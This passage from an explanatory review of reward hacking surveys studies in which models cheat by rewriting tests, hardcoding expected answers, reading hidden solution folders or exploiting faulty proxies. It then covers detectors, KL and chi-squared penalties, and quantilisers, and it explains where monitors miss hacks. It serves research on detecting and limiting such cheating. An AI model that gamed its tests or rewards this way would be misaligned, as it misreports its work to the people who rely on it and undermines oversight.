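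The method of cheating also suggests that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct learned to cheat from the demonstrations. It almost always rewrote the test. A smaller model that had learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone left the test as it was and changed the target number to one it could reach.

Khalifa and colleagues trained three small models on sets of 2,000 demonstrations, of which 5, 10 or 20 percent were hacks. The models started cheating earlier when the share of hacks was higher. Llama-3.2-3B reached a cheating rate of about 80 percent at all three shares. With 5 percent hacks, Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19 percent and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B at about 40 percent. With 10 or 20 percent, both reached between 45 and 52 percent.

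The model also cheated more often on other programming tasks. On a standard set of coding problems, a monitoring model classified 3 percent of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's apparently successful solutions as cheating before this training and 38 percent afterwards. In most of the later cases, Qwen wrote the expected answers to visible tests directly into the code, which the demonstrations had not shown. Human labels showed moderate to substantial agreement with the monitor's, so the size of the increase is less certain than the rates in the arithmetic game.

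When Khalifa and colleagues removed the hacks from the demonstrations and repeated the reinforcement learning with the same faulty proxy, cheating stayed near zero. True performance reached about 78 percent, higher than under any other correction they tried. So good demonstrations protected this model from a misspecified reward. But to select them, the researchers needed an exact test of whether each one was correct, and anyone with such a test could have used it as the reward. Filtering still has a practical advantage, because it checks each demonstration only once, whereas a reward has to score every attempt during training. Filtering is therefore possible where checking is reliable but too slow or expensive to repeat for every attempt.

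A small share of bad examples may matter less when no reinforcement learning follows. In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 answers about coding, finance, health or law, with between 10 and 90 percent of them wrong. The abstract describes a dramatic loss of accuracy when 10 to 25 percent of the answers are wrong, but the results section calls the effect insignificant. The paper consistently reports that performance deteriorates badly once more than half of the answers are wrong. If the results section is right about the smaller shares, the finding is still consistent with *Countdown-Code*, where the models hardly cheated immediately after imitation and cheating became common only when reinforcement learning began to reward it.

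A model trained on wrong demonstrations can also learn bad behaviour beyond the errors they contain. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests from a single field, each paired with a wrong answer. After training on bad car maintenance advice, the model suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. When they mixed correct and incorrect answers, the extent of such behaviour depended on the share of incorrect ones. After training on insecure code had made a model malicious, further training on 200 harmless examples suppressed the effect completely.

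Checking only the outcome of each demonstration may not prevent a model from learning to hack. Azarbal describes a case in which training on perfectly labelled outcomes increased a model's tendency to hack, even on problems from the same distribution. The method was somewhat artificial, since it generated answers under one prompt and trained the model on them under another. According to the discussion of *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, half of the written reasoning in the examples mentioned a test case, and 32 percent stated an intention to pass the tests. The model plausibly learned from this reasoning as well as from the honest answers, in which case the designers would have to check both.

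### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Copying a teacher has limited use if the system has to work in a new environment or do better than the teacher. Inverse reinforcement learning therefore uses the teacher's behaviour as evidence about a reward, which the system can then pursue in its own way. A robot that infers that its owner wants a clean floor could take a better route than she does, or clean a house she has never seen.

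The inference normally assumes that the person acts optimally, or optimally with random slips. Some ambiguity remains even then, but much of it is harmless. Doubling every reward, for example, leaves the ranking of policies as it was. A deeper problem appears when nobody knows how rational the person is. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by two unknowns. One is a reward function R, which represents what the person wants. The other is a planner p, which turns any reward into a policy and contains all of the person's skill, habits and biases. An observer sees only the result,

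π = p(R).

Many pairs of planner and reward produce the same policy. Suppose a woman can sweep a dirty floor each evening or leave it, and she always sweeps. Armstrong and Mindermann give three ways to construct a pair that fits any given behaviour, including hers.

| Planner | Reward for sweeping | Reward for leaving the dirt | What a robot would do with this reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: sweeps whatever the reward is | 0 | 0 | Either action, since both score the same |
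| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 | Sweep |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 | Leave the dirt |

All three pairs predict that she will sweep every evening, but each implies that she wants something completely different. A robot that adopted the third pair would therefore leave the floor dirty as a way of serving her.

The greedy pair's reward gives 1 to whatever a person does and 0 to everything else, so on this account nobody ever makes a mistake. The pair looks sensible only because she happened to act sensibly. If she often left the dirt until morning because she was too tired, the same construction would give 1 to leaving it.

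Watching her for longer does not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows exactly what she would do in every situation, and the three pairs still fit. Asking her what she wants does not settle it either, because her reply is more behaviour that each planner can reproduce. Armstrong and Mindermann also use a theorem about corrupted rewards from Everitt and colleagues to show that an observer who assumes nothing about her planner cannot rule out serving her real aims very badly.

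### Why the simplest explanation is no help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that generates both. The theory that a woman is anti-greedy and dislikes sweeping sounds contrived, so one might expect this measure to rule it out.

Suppose the shortest program for the woman's complete policy, which covers what she would do in every situation, has a million lines. In any pair that explains her behaviour, running the planner on the reward reproduces that policy, so no such pair can be much shorter than a million lines. The indifferent pair needs those million lines plus a few more that ignore the reward. The greedy pair needs them plus a rule that gives 1 to the action the policy would choose, and the anti-greedy pair adds only some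 minus signs. So all three are about as short as an explanation can be.

The explanation people would accept is probably longer, because it has to state both what she wants and where she falls short of it, such as how tired she must be before she leaves the dirt. Armstrong and Mindermann use the example of anchoring, in which irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay for something. A full account of someone's planner would have to give the strength of this effect for chocolate and for wine, and explain the difference. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this part of the argument as a conjecture supported by examples, since proving it would require a formal definition of a reasonable explanation.

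Their result about reversed rewards does not need the conjecture. For any planner p, define its negative by −p(R) = p(−R), so that it treats every reward as if the sign were the other way round. Then

−p(−R) = p(R) = π.

If a sensible pair fits the behaviour, the pair with both signs reversed fits it equally well, and its program differs in length by only a few symbols. So even if the sensible explanation were the shortest, a preference for simplicity would barely favour it over one in which the person wants the exact opposite.

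One objection is that program length depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the correct pair has the code "0" and every other pair has an extremely long code. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and restrict their claim to reasonable languages, meaning those that can express operations such as reversing a sign in a short program. A designer who chose the special language would have to know the correct pair first. They also found that the indifferent pair is still among the simplest under measures that count running time as well as length.

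### What a normative assumption adds

The designers can rule out the bad pairs only by adding an assumption about what people are likely to want or how their behaviour relates to what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption, because observation alone cannot supply it. Even a weak one helps a good deal. If the robot assumes that people usually choose what they value, it can reject the anti-greedy account of the woman who sweeps.

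The most common assumption in practice is noisy rationality, on which the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value. With two actions this gives

R(sweep) − R(leave) = log[P(sweep)/P(leave)].

If a woman sweeps on three evenings out of four, the formula implies that she values sweeping more than leaving the dirt by log 3, or about 1.1. Her occasional lapse doesn't distort the inference. But if tiredness makes her leave the dirt on three evenings out of four, the same formula gives −1.1, and the robot infers that she prefers a dirty floor. This happens because the formula assumes that mistakes are random, so it counts a systematic mistake as a preference. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a promising attempt to relax this assumption, in which the program starts from noisy rationality and adjusts its model of the planner to fit someone who errs systematically.

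A system that can influence people needs further assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a program that shows people manipulative advertisements and infers from their purchases that they really like the products. The purchases could mean that the advertising changed people's reward, or that it left their reward unchanged and disrupted their planner. If the program assigns even a small probability to the first explanation, pushing people towards wants that are very easy to satisfy may raise its expected reward. Ruling this out requires a judgement about which wants count as the person's own.

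### How far shared assumptions go

People infer one another's aims all the time, often correctly as far as anyone can tell, and observers often agree. A neighbour who sees the tired woman leave the dirt does not conclude that she likes it. If the problem were as bad as the theorem suggests, the neighbour could not rule that out either.

Armstrong and Mindermann agree about the facts but conclude that people must be relying on shared assumptions that go beyond simplicity when they succeed, since the theorem applies to them too. Usable normative assumptions therefore exist and are widespread. This supports the weak reading of the claim about remedies, that they need outside information, and counts against the strong reading, that obtaining this information is as hard as writing the reward.

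The designers still have to get these assumptions, which people use without being able to state, into a machine. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to social skills, which feel simple but are very hard to write down as an algorithm. They use a poker hand to show how much people take for granted. Alice calls with a strong hand that Bob can beat only if he holds one unlikely pair of cards. She may want the money and have worked out that the odds favor her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have decided from his confident play that he has the better hand. In this situation the two rewards are exact opposites. An observer would normally find out which one she has by watching what she does when she knows Bob's cards, but interpreting that already requires many assumptions about how people act on what they know.

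Agreement between observers also has limits. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, people disagreed about which choice between gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. People's reports of their own values can depend on the order of the questions. Such disagreements hardly matter for a robot that sweeps floors, since almost everyone would interpret its owner's behaviour the same way. They matter much more when a system has to infer what someone wants from a medical treatment or a financial risk. Two careful observers may attribute different aims to the same person, and watching more of that person's choices will not show which observer is right.

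## Can anomaly detection catch what the reward misses?

An anomaly detector leaves the proxy reward in place and raises an alarm when the system's behaviour differs from a sample that its designers consider normal. This can catch cheating that nobody thought to forbid. But the detector can also flag harmless behaviour and miss bad behaviour that looks normal, so the designers need further information to interpret the alarms. Some recent detectors need little of it, in one case 32 labelled examples, although researchers have mostly tested them on loopholes they planted themselves.

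### Four choices

To build a detector, designers pick a sample of normal behaviour, define a distance from it, set a threshold beyond which behaviour counts as abnormal, and decide what happens after an alarm.

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, make these choices for language models that train on a score learned from human preferences. Their normal sample consists of responses from the model before reinforcement learning, when it has only imitated demonstrations. The program that produces the score also turns each response into a list of numbers z, and the distance is

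d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).

Here μ is the average of the normal responses and Σ describes how much their numbers vary, separately and together. If the numbers vary independently, a difference of 3 from the average adds 9 to d² for a number that usually varies by 1, but only 0.09 for one that usually varies by 10. Miao and colleagues assume that the normal responses follow a bell-shaped distribution, so they can calculate how likely a normal response is to be at least as far from the average as the one being checked. They flag the response if this probability is below a threshold such as 0.01. They use the share of flagged responses as a measure of how severe the hacking is, and a rise in that share can be a reason to stop training.

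Hacked responses were consistently outliers across four language models and 15 datasets. GPT-4 labelled which responses were hacked, so this finding depends on the accuracy of its labels.

The most obvious outside standard here is the normal sample, which the designers treat as acceptable. The distance is another, because it determines which differences matter. Suppose the designers of the cleaning robot have a record of tidy runs, in which the robot collects the dirt once and waits. If the distance is based on how often the robot dumps dirt, the endless loop stands out. But if it is based only on how clean the floor is at the end of a run, a loop that ends with a collection looks normal.

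The detector's threshold is less like a description of the task, but setting it requires judging how many false alarms are worth accepting to catch one hack. The response to an alarm also depends on a judgement about what is acceptable. Stopping training early, for example, assumes that the model at that point is good enough to use.

### When behaviour changes suddenly

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) proposed anomaly detection for reward hacking after finding that hacking could appear abruptly. They built four environments with misspecified rewards: traffic control, pandemic response, blood glucose management and an Atari game. They varied the agents' capability through model size, action resolution, observation noise and training time. More capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward. At certain capability levels, the agents' behaviour changed qualitatively and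 the true reward dropped sharply.

In one traffic task, an agent drives a car that has to merge onto a highway. The proxy reward is the average speed of all the cars, and the true reward depends on their average commute time. Smaller models merge, but larger models stop the car before it joins the highway so that the many cars already there can keep moving fast. This raises the average speed, but the stopped car never reaches its destination. A designer who tested only the smaller models would not have seen this behavior.

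Pan and colleagues set a task in which a detector has to recognise aberrant policies by comparing them with a trusted policy. They include several simple detectors as baselines.

Researchers who build a benchmark can train a trusted policy on the true reward, but designers who have only a misspecified reward cannot. If they could, they would have little need for a detector. A good benchmark score with such a trusted policy would therefore show that distance from the policy can be used to detect anomalies, but not that anyone could obtain the policy in practice.

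There may be an easier way to get a trusted policy. The smaller traffic models were trained on the faulty proxy but still merged, because they were not capable enough to find the exploit. Designers could use such a model after checking that it drives acceptably. They would need to recognise acceptable driving, but not to write down a reward for it.

### Good novelties and familiar faults

An anomaly detector that measures only how much behaviour differs from a normal sample wrongly flags good behaviour that is new and misses bad behaviour that is already in the sample.

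Suppose the cleaning robot learns to move a chair to reach the dust behind it. If no recorded run includes a moved chair, the robot looks abnormal even though it is cleaning better. This is a serious problem for anomaly detection during training, because training is meant to change behaviour. The opposite error happens for the same reason as in cloning. If some recorded runs include hiding dirt under a rug, a robot that does the same looks normal.

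Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. A looser threshold lets the robot move chairs, but it also allows more harmful odd behaviour. Adding runs with moved chairs to the normal sample would fix that particular false alarm, but someone must first decide that moving chairs is acceptable.

An agent can also behave normally for the wrong reason. Çağatan and Zhao tested language models on a small board with a tile that may shut the agent down. A hidden score measured whether the agent left the interruption alone. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored well because it mistook the tile for an item to collect and walked into it. A detector that compared only the agent's moves with a safe agent's would not have flagged it.

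### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose 1 percent of a system's runs are hacks, and a detector catches 90 percent of the hacks but flags 5 percent of the legitimate runs. Out of 10,000 runs, 100 are hacks and the detector catches 90 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 legitimate runs. Only 90 of the 585 flagged runs, or about 15 percent, are hacks.

The alarms are still useful if someone can inspect the flagged runs. Reading those 585 runs turns up 90 hacks, compared with about six in 585 runs chosen at random. An automatic penalty is riskier, because it would punish between five and six honest runs for every hack. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could flag no more than about 0.9 percent of honest runs. Miao and colleagues' threshold of 0.01 is close to that limit, provided their assumption about the distribution holds.

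The share of hacks also affects published scores. Researchers often report F1, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are real) with recall (the share of hacks caught):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

For the same detector, with 90 percent of hacks caught and 5 percent of honest runs flagged, the figures are:

| Share of runs that are hacks | Share of alarms that are real | F1 |
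|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 26% |
| 10% | 67% | 77% |
| 50% | 95% | 92% |

A high F1 on a benchmark where half the runs are hacks is therefore weak evidence of how well a detector would work on a system that rarely cheats. How often current models cheat depends heavily on the opportunity. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 on two existing sets of programming tasks. In one set, the tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating, and the models cheated on 78 to 100 percent of tasks. In the other, EvilGenie, they cheated on at most 2 percent. At a 2 percent cheating rate, about 27 percent of the example detector's alarms would be real.

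### Language models as judges

The simplest detector for a language model's work is another language model that reads it. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave coding agents problems that they could easily cheat on, for example by writing the expected test results into the program or editing the test files. They compared human review with three detectors: a language model judge, tests hidden from the agent, and a check for edited test files. The judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and the hidden tests improved detection only minimally.

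Subtler cases are harder to detect. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, assembled 517 long coding sessions, of which 249 were honest and the rest contained hacks of 54 kinds. Claude Opus 4.5 generated the sessions from a list of these kinds, and three software engineers reviewed them, rejecting about a fifth. GPT-5.2's detection score, an average of F1 for hacked and honest sessions, was 45 percent when it judged each session alone and 63 percent when it saw several together.

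Showing the judge several sessions lets it infer what normal behaviour looks like without a description. Deshpande and colleagues found that detection improved when more of the sessions in a group were honest, so the method helps most when a system seldom cheats and less as hacking becomes more common. The models also had more trouble detecting hacks that depended on the meaning of the work than hacks visible in the form of the code, whereas people detected both well.

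### Measuring how much reasoning an answer needed

A model can also hide a hack behind reasoning that looks sound. For example, it may find the answer to a mathematics problem in the prompt and then write a plausible derivation that ends with it. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a detection method, TRACE, based on the assumption that exploiting a loophole takes less work than solving the task.

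TRACE cuts off the model's written reasoning at several points and makes the model answer each time. It then plots the average proxy reward against the share of the reasoning used, and takes the area under the curve as the score. The score is about 0.1 if the model can earn the reward only after nine tenths of its reasoning, and about 0.9 if one tenth is enough, in which case the remaining reasoning was probably unnecessary. The threshold for flagging cheating is the average score of the model before reinforcement learning, which Wang, Joshi and colleagues assume did not cheat.

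To test this, they planted loopholes. In some mathematics problems, the correct answer appeared as the problem's ID number, and in others the checker accepted any negative number. In the coding tasks, either the prompt contained a solution or the checker accepted any program containing the word "else". They could then label hacks exactly by removing the fault from the checker or replacing the planted answer with a wrong one. A response that earned the reward only with the loophole counted as a hack.

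In one test, TRACE reached an F1 of nearly 100 percent on mathematics, compared with about 70 percent for a language model that read the reasoning. On code, TRACE scored about 60 percent and the other detector less than 10. When only a quarter of the mathematics problems contained the planted answer, TRACE still scored above 80 percent. Its scores also helped to find a loophole. A program sorted the responses into two groups by score, and a language model then compared the groups and correctly pointed to the identification numbers.

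TRACE can run without labelled hacks, which are needed only to show that it works. It relies on the earlier model being honest and on cheating being easier than honest work. If the earlier model already cheats on some problems, its average score is higher and the detector becomes less sensitive. Wang, Joshi and colleagues suggest setting the threshold using a small set of problems believed to have no loopholes, which somebody would have to check.

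An honest model that learned to reach answers sooner might also look like it is cheating. This did not happen in the paper's experiments, where models trained without loopholes kept low scores. But the paper warns that a model that keeps writing after it knows the answer could raise its score without cheating. The method also works poorly on multiple-choice questions, because a model can guess the answer without using its reasoning.

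### Looking inside the model

In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) use the model's internal calculations. For each response, they compute a gradient, the direction in which a small set of adjustable parameters would have to move to make the response's reasoning more likely. They compress each gradient into a shorter list of numbers, called a fingerprint, and use a standard algorithm to sort the fingerprints into two groups.

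The algorithm does not identify which group contains the hacks, so someone has to inspect the 16 responses nearest the centre of each group and label the groups. In the experiments, a strong language model did this by looking for suspicious patterns, without being told what the loophole was. The labels on these 32 responses then determine the score of every other response.

On code and on multiple-choice logic questions, the fingerprints achieved an F1 of around 80 percent, compared with about 60 percent for TRACE. A language model reading the reasoning scored about 40 percent on the logic questions and 10 percent on code. On mathematics, the fingerprints detected hacking from the earliest checkpoints, but their F1 fell once hacking had become the normal behaviour, at more than 90 percent of responses, because the algorithm tends to form groups of similar size.

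Wang, Pham and colleagues also used detection to repair a partly corrupted model. They stopped training before hacking took over and collected responses that earned the reward. They then used different methods to choose which of them to fine-tune the model on. The table gives the fine-tuned model's accuracy without help from the loophole.

| Model | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the loophole throughout | 5.7% | 16.2% |
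| Stopped before hacking took over | 30.5% | 19.6% |
| Then fine-tuned on a random selection | 32.0% | 15.9% |
| Then fine-tuned on TRACE's selection | 35.0% | 15.4% |
| Then fine-tuned on the fingerprints' selection | 37.1% | 23.3% |
| Trained without the loophole | 48.4% | 36.5% |

Most of the recovery in mathematics came from stopping early. Choosing when to stop requires some idea of how far hacking has spread, which was easy to measure here because the loophole was planted. The fingerprints helped usefully in both tasks, but the model still performed well below one trained without the loophole. On code, TRACE's selection left the model worse than before fine-tuning.

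Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, start from a description of cheating. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences about everyday matters, in which only one sentence of each pair expressed an easy but illegitimate shortcut. They averaged the difference between the model's internal activations for the two sentences across 60 of the pairs to get a "shortcut" direction. They then measured how far the activations in coding runs pointed in that direction.

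The models could rewrite the tests that graded them, so the hacks were easy to label. A randomly chosen hack had about a 97 percent chance of scoring higher on the shortcut direction than a randomly chosen honest run. For control directions such as formality and code style, the figure was between 51 and 57 percent, close to guessing. Wu and Tang built the shortcut direction without any hacked code. But they also tried directions for deception and for awareness of being tested, which tracked hacking less closely, and they needed labelled runs to learn which of the three worked best.

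### Planting the hacks

When researchers plant a loophole, they can record directly whether an agent uses it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) does this in 21 text-based games. Each game has a simulated file system with opportunities to cheat, such as a hidden solution, a bug in the game's code or a file with the opponent's instructions. A rule assigns 1 to any action that uses one of these and 0 to all others. Twelve models cheated in 17.2 percent of trajectories on average, from 8.5 percent for GPT-5.4 to 28.5 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast.

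Roth, Bercovich and Efroni applied the idea to 89 realistic programming tasks. They put the solution and the tests in a folder called "admin" and installed a program that recorded every access to these files. They ran five models on each task, with instructions ranging from no warning to an explicit ban on reading the folder.

| Instruction | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 34.5% | 47.7% |
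| Avoid any unintended way to solve the task | 15.9% | 59.8% |
| Do not read the folder | 0% | 16.3% |

The general warning more than halved the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the specific ban eliminated it. But designers can ban a particular hack only if they know about it. These rates also cast doubt on TRACE's assumption that a model is honest before further training. At the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol without a warning, about 90 percent of the alarms from the example detector in the base-rate calculation would be correct, but a sample of the model's usual behaviour would poorly represent honest work.

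The record of file access is accurate, but calling each access a hack is the designers' decision. A note in the folder says the folder holds reference solutions and tests but does not explicitly forbid reading them. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, disclosed this in its final report and offered to redo the task without them. The program counted this as a hack, though a user might well have found it acceptable.

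### Is it enough to recognise bad behaviour?

One defence of anomaly detection is that a detector only has to recognise bad behaviour, which is much easier than defining good behaviour. Several of these results support that defence. Labels on 32 responses were enough to sort thousands of others, and sentences about everyday shortcuts helped to find cheating in code. Neither method required anyone to define a correct program. This counts against the strong reading, that the outside standard is as hard to get right as the reward.

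But recognising bad behaviour requires knowing what the task is for. A robot that keeps dumping dirt is malfunctioning in a household, but not in a factory that is testing its motor for wear. Measuring its behaviour alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

A hack is also much easier to recognise after someone has pointed it out. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni acknowledge that their program misses any exploit that does not touch the planted files, so their rates are lower bounds. Measuring distance from normal behaviour could catch some of these exploits, but it would also flag harmless new behaviour, and somebody would have to tell the two apart.

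Planted loopholes let researchers count the hacks that a detector misses. Outside such tests, if a detector raises no alarms, the system may be honest or the detector may be missing every hack. The designers cannot tell which from the proxy reward, because a successful hack earns the same reward as honest work. A theorem establishes a similar limit for the records of automatic checkers. The designers therefore also have to inspect some of the unflagged runs, using a check that can recognise a correct result. This is even more necessary if they train the model to avoid alarms, since it may learn to hack in ways that the detector does not catch.

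## Can limiting or hedging the optimisation avoid the need for another standard?

The remaining remedies keep the faulty proxy reward but change how the system pursues it. Designers can limit how far the system moves from familiar behaviour, or make it treat the written reward as evidence of what they want and hedge against misinterpreting it. Neither approach requires them to specify good behaviour, so these remedies are the most likely to provide a counterexample to the claim that every remedy relies on another correct specification. Every method below still makes assumptions, but some are much weaker than a description of the task, and some need to hold only for behaviour that already occurs.

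### A penalty for leaving the trusted policy

Developers who train language models on human preferences commonly subtract a penalty from the proxy reward. The penalty grows as the new policy π moves away from a trusted policy π₀, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The system then maximises

average proxy reward of π − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the sum of π(x) log(π(x)/π₀(x)) over all possible responses x. It is zero when the two policies are identical, and it grows when π often gives responses that π₀ rarely gives. The number β sets the size of the penalty for moving away from π₀.

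The best policy under this objective multiplies the trusted policy's probability for each response by exp(proxy reward/β), then rescales the results to add up to 1. A response that the trusted policy never gives keeps a probability of zero. Among the others, a higher proxy reward always brings a larger multiplier, whether or not the response is better.

Suppose the cleaning robot's trusted policy waits beside the dirt in 20 percent of runs, collects it once in 79 percent, and loops in 1 percent. At γ = 0.9, these runs have proxy returns of 0, 1 and 5.26, and true returns of 0, 10 and 5.26. If the robot chooses among them at the start of each run, the formula gives these results:

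| β | Waits | Collects once | Loops | Average proxy return | Average true return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy | 20% | 79% | 1% | 0.84 | 7.95 |
| 5 | 17% | 81% | 2% | 0.93 | 8.21 |
| 2 | 12% | 79% | 8% | 1.24 | 8.38 |
| 1 | 5% | 50% | 45% | 2.88 | 7.39 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 2% | 98% | 5.19 | 5.33 |

With a fairly strong penalty, the robot improves on the trusted policy, mainly because it waits less often. At β = 1 it is already worse than the trusted policy. The proxy return rises with each row down the table, so the designers need some other measure to choose β.

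### When the proxy's errors are extreme

The loop's proxy return is only about five times that of honest work. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines proxies that occasionally overrate a response by an enormous amount. The proxy reward is modelled as the true reward plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds x eventually shrinks more slowly than e^(−tx) for every t above zero. The paper proves that, with a heavy-tailed error, some policies earn arbitrarily high proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence.

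For example, suppose the chance of an error above x is 1/x³, a heavy tail. Errors above a million then have a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. A new policy could raise this to 1 in 100,000 and otherwise behave exactly like the trusted one. Its average proxy reward would rise by at least 10, while its KL divergence from the trusted policy would be only about 0.0003. The true reward would hardly change, because 99,999 out of 100,000 responses would be the same as before. If the chance of an error above x were e^(−x), a light tail, the same increase in the probability of errors above a million would require a KL divergence of about 10.

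If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit. But independence is a demanding condition. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the proxy is exactly right about very good and very bad answers but noisy about mediocre ones. Selecting answers with ever higher proxy scores then favours mediocre answers whose scores are inflated by error, and the average true reward returns to its starting level.

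To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one small and one medium-sized. The scores of tens of thousands of sampled texts looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for texts that the medium-sized model overrated. Using the best one they found in 1 percent of responses would require a KL divergence of 13.35, because the text is so improbable, and would raise the average reward by less than 0.03. These results suggest that the errors of these reward models are light-tailed, although the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts. They think the errors are probably not independent, so the KL penalty alone can't explain why this kind of training has worked.

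The theorem shows that bad policies exist, but training may not find them. The extreme case also can't arise if the reward has an upper limit, as when a program scores each answer as 0 or 1. But limiting the reward can be a mistake. If a stock-trading agent's penalty stops growing beyond a certain loss, the agent has no reason to avoid a much larger one. A designer who relies on a KL penalty therefore needs some knowledge of the proxy's errors as well as a trusted policy.

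### A guarantee that needs only a correlation

*Correlated Proxies* replaces the assumption about errors with the assumption that the proxy reward and the true reward have a correlation r above zero across the states and actions that the trusted policy visits. Elsewhere, the two rewards can differ by any amount. In the highway task, for instance, average speed is a fair proxy for short commutes until a car blocks the slip road.

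Under this assumption,

true gain ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)].

Both gains are improvements over the trusted policy, measured in standard deviations of the reward under that policy. The χ² divergence compares how often the two policies visit each state and take each action there. It is the average ratio of the new policy's frequency to the trusted policy's, minus 1, with the average taken over what the new policy does. The new policy must also do only things that the trusted policy sometimes does.

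At r = 0.6, a proxy gain of 1 with a χ² of 1 guarantees a true gain of at least (1 − 0.8)/0.6, or about 0.33. If the same proxy gain required a χ² of 4, the formula would give −1, so no true gain would be guaranteed. With a χ² of 4 but r = 0.9, the guaranteed gain would be about 0.14.

The cleaning robot's pick-up reward technically qualifies, since its correlation with the true reward is about 0.15 under the trusted policy in the table above. The correlation is this low because a robot waiting on a clean floor earns the true reward at every step but never earns the proxy reward. At this correlation, the formula guarantees an improvement only if the proxy gain is at least 99 percent of the largest gain possible at that χ². So the guarantee is useful only with a fairly good proxy, even though a positive correlation is easy to obtain.

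The penalty in this theorem covers the states a policy reaches as well as its actions, while the usual penalty covers only actions. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy gave only slightly less insulin each time than the trusted policy, but the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range. *Correlated Proxies* proves that almost no penalty on actions alone can provide a general guarantee. For a chatbot that gives a single response, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent.

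The next table gives the true reward in three simulations. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Policy | Traffic | Pandemic response | Glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy reward, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| Proxy reward, χ² penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
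| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

The χ² penalty recovered most of the possible improvement in two simulations and little of it in the pandemic one. These results are for whichever of several penalty weights scored best on the true reward, which designers would not have. The weight given by the theorem depends on r, which also depends on the true reward. Designers could estimate r by asking people to rate a sample of the trusted policy's behaviour. Those ratings would be a second outside standard, but they would cover only ordinary behaviour, which people are relatively good at judging.

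### Choosing from the top of a trusted distribution

A quantiliser limits the optimisation more directly. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it as a safer alternative to agents that maximise (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015). She was concerned about a program that tries to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash.

The designers supply a base distribution over actions, such as a record of what people do, and a fraction q. The quantiliser ranks the actions by proxy reward and picks at random from the top q of the distribution. At q = 1 it imitates the base distribution. As q approaches 0, it comes closer to maximising the proxy reward over the actions that the base distribution contains.

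The guarantee holds because the quantiliser discards every action below the cut-off and divides the remaining probabilities by q, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. With q = 0.01, an action with a base probability of 0.00001 rises to at most 0.001. If the base distribution causes an average harm of h, on any scale that starts at zero, the quantiliser causes an average harm of at most h/q, even if nobody has described that harm. A small KL divergence doesn't give this protection. In the heavy-tailed example, a divergence of only 0.0003 made a class of responses ten trillion times as likely.

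A quantiliser also ignores how much better one action scores than another, which helps the cleaning robot. Given the trusted policy from the earlier table, a quantiliser with q = 0.5 collects once in 98 percent of runs and loops in 2 percent. Its average true return is 9.9, compared with a best of 8.38 in the KL table. But at q = 0.01, the top 1 percent of runs are all loops, and the true return drops to 5.26. The designers have to set q well above the share of runs that are bad but score highly, so they need at least a rough idea of that share.

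Quantilising can multiply an action's probability by up to 1/q at each choice, and the risk accumulates over repeated choices. Over 1,000 independent choices, an action with a probability of 0.00001 has about a 1 percent chance of occurring at least once. If q is 0.01, quantilising can raise the action's probability to 0.001, which raises that chance to about 63 percent. A base distribution that is safe enough to copy may therefore be too dangerous to quantilise.

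A safe quantiliser is not necessarily useful. Kwa and colleagues analysed the selection of responses whose proxy reward exceeds a rising threshold, which amounts to quantilising with an ever smaller q. If the errors are independent of the true reward and have a much heavier tail, a slightly stronger condition than heavy tails alone, the average true reward returns to that of the base distribution. The optimisation would then leave the designers no better or worse off on average.

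### Treating the written reward as evidence

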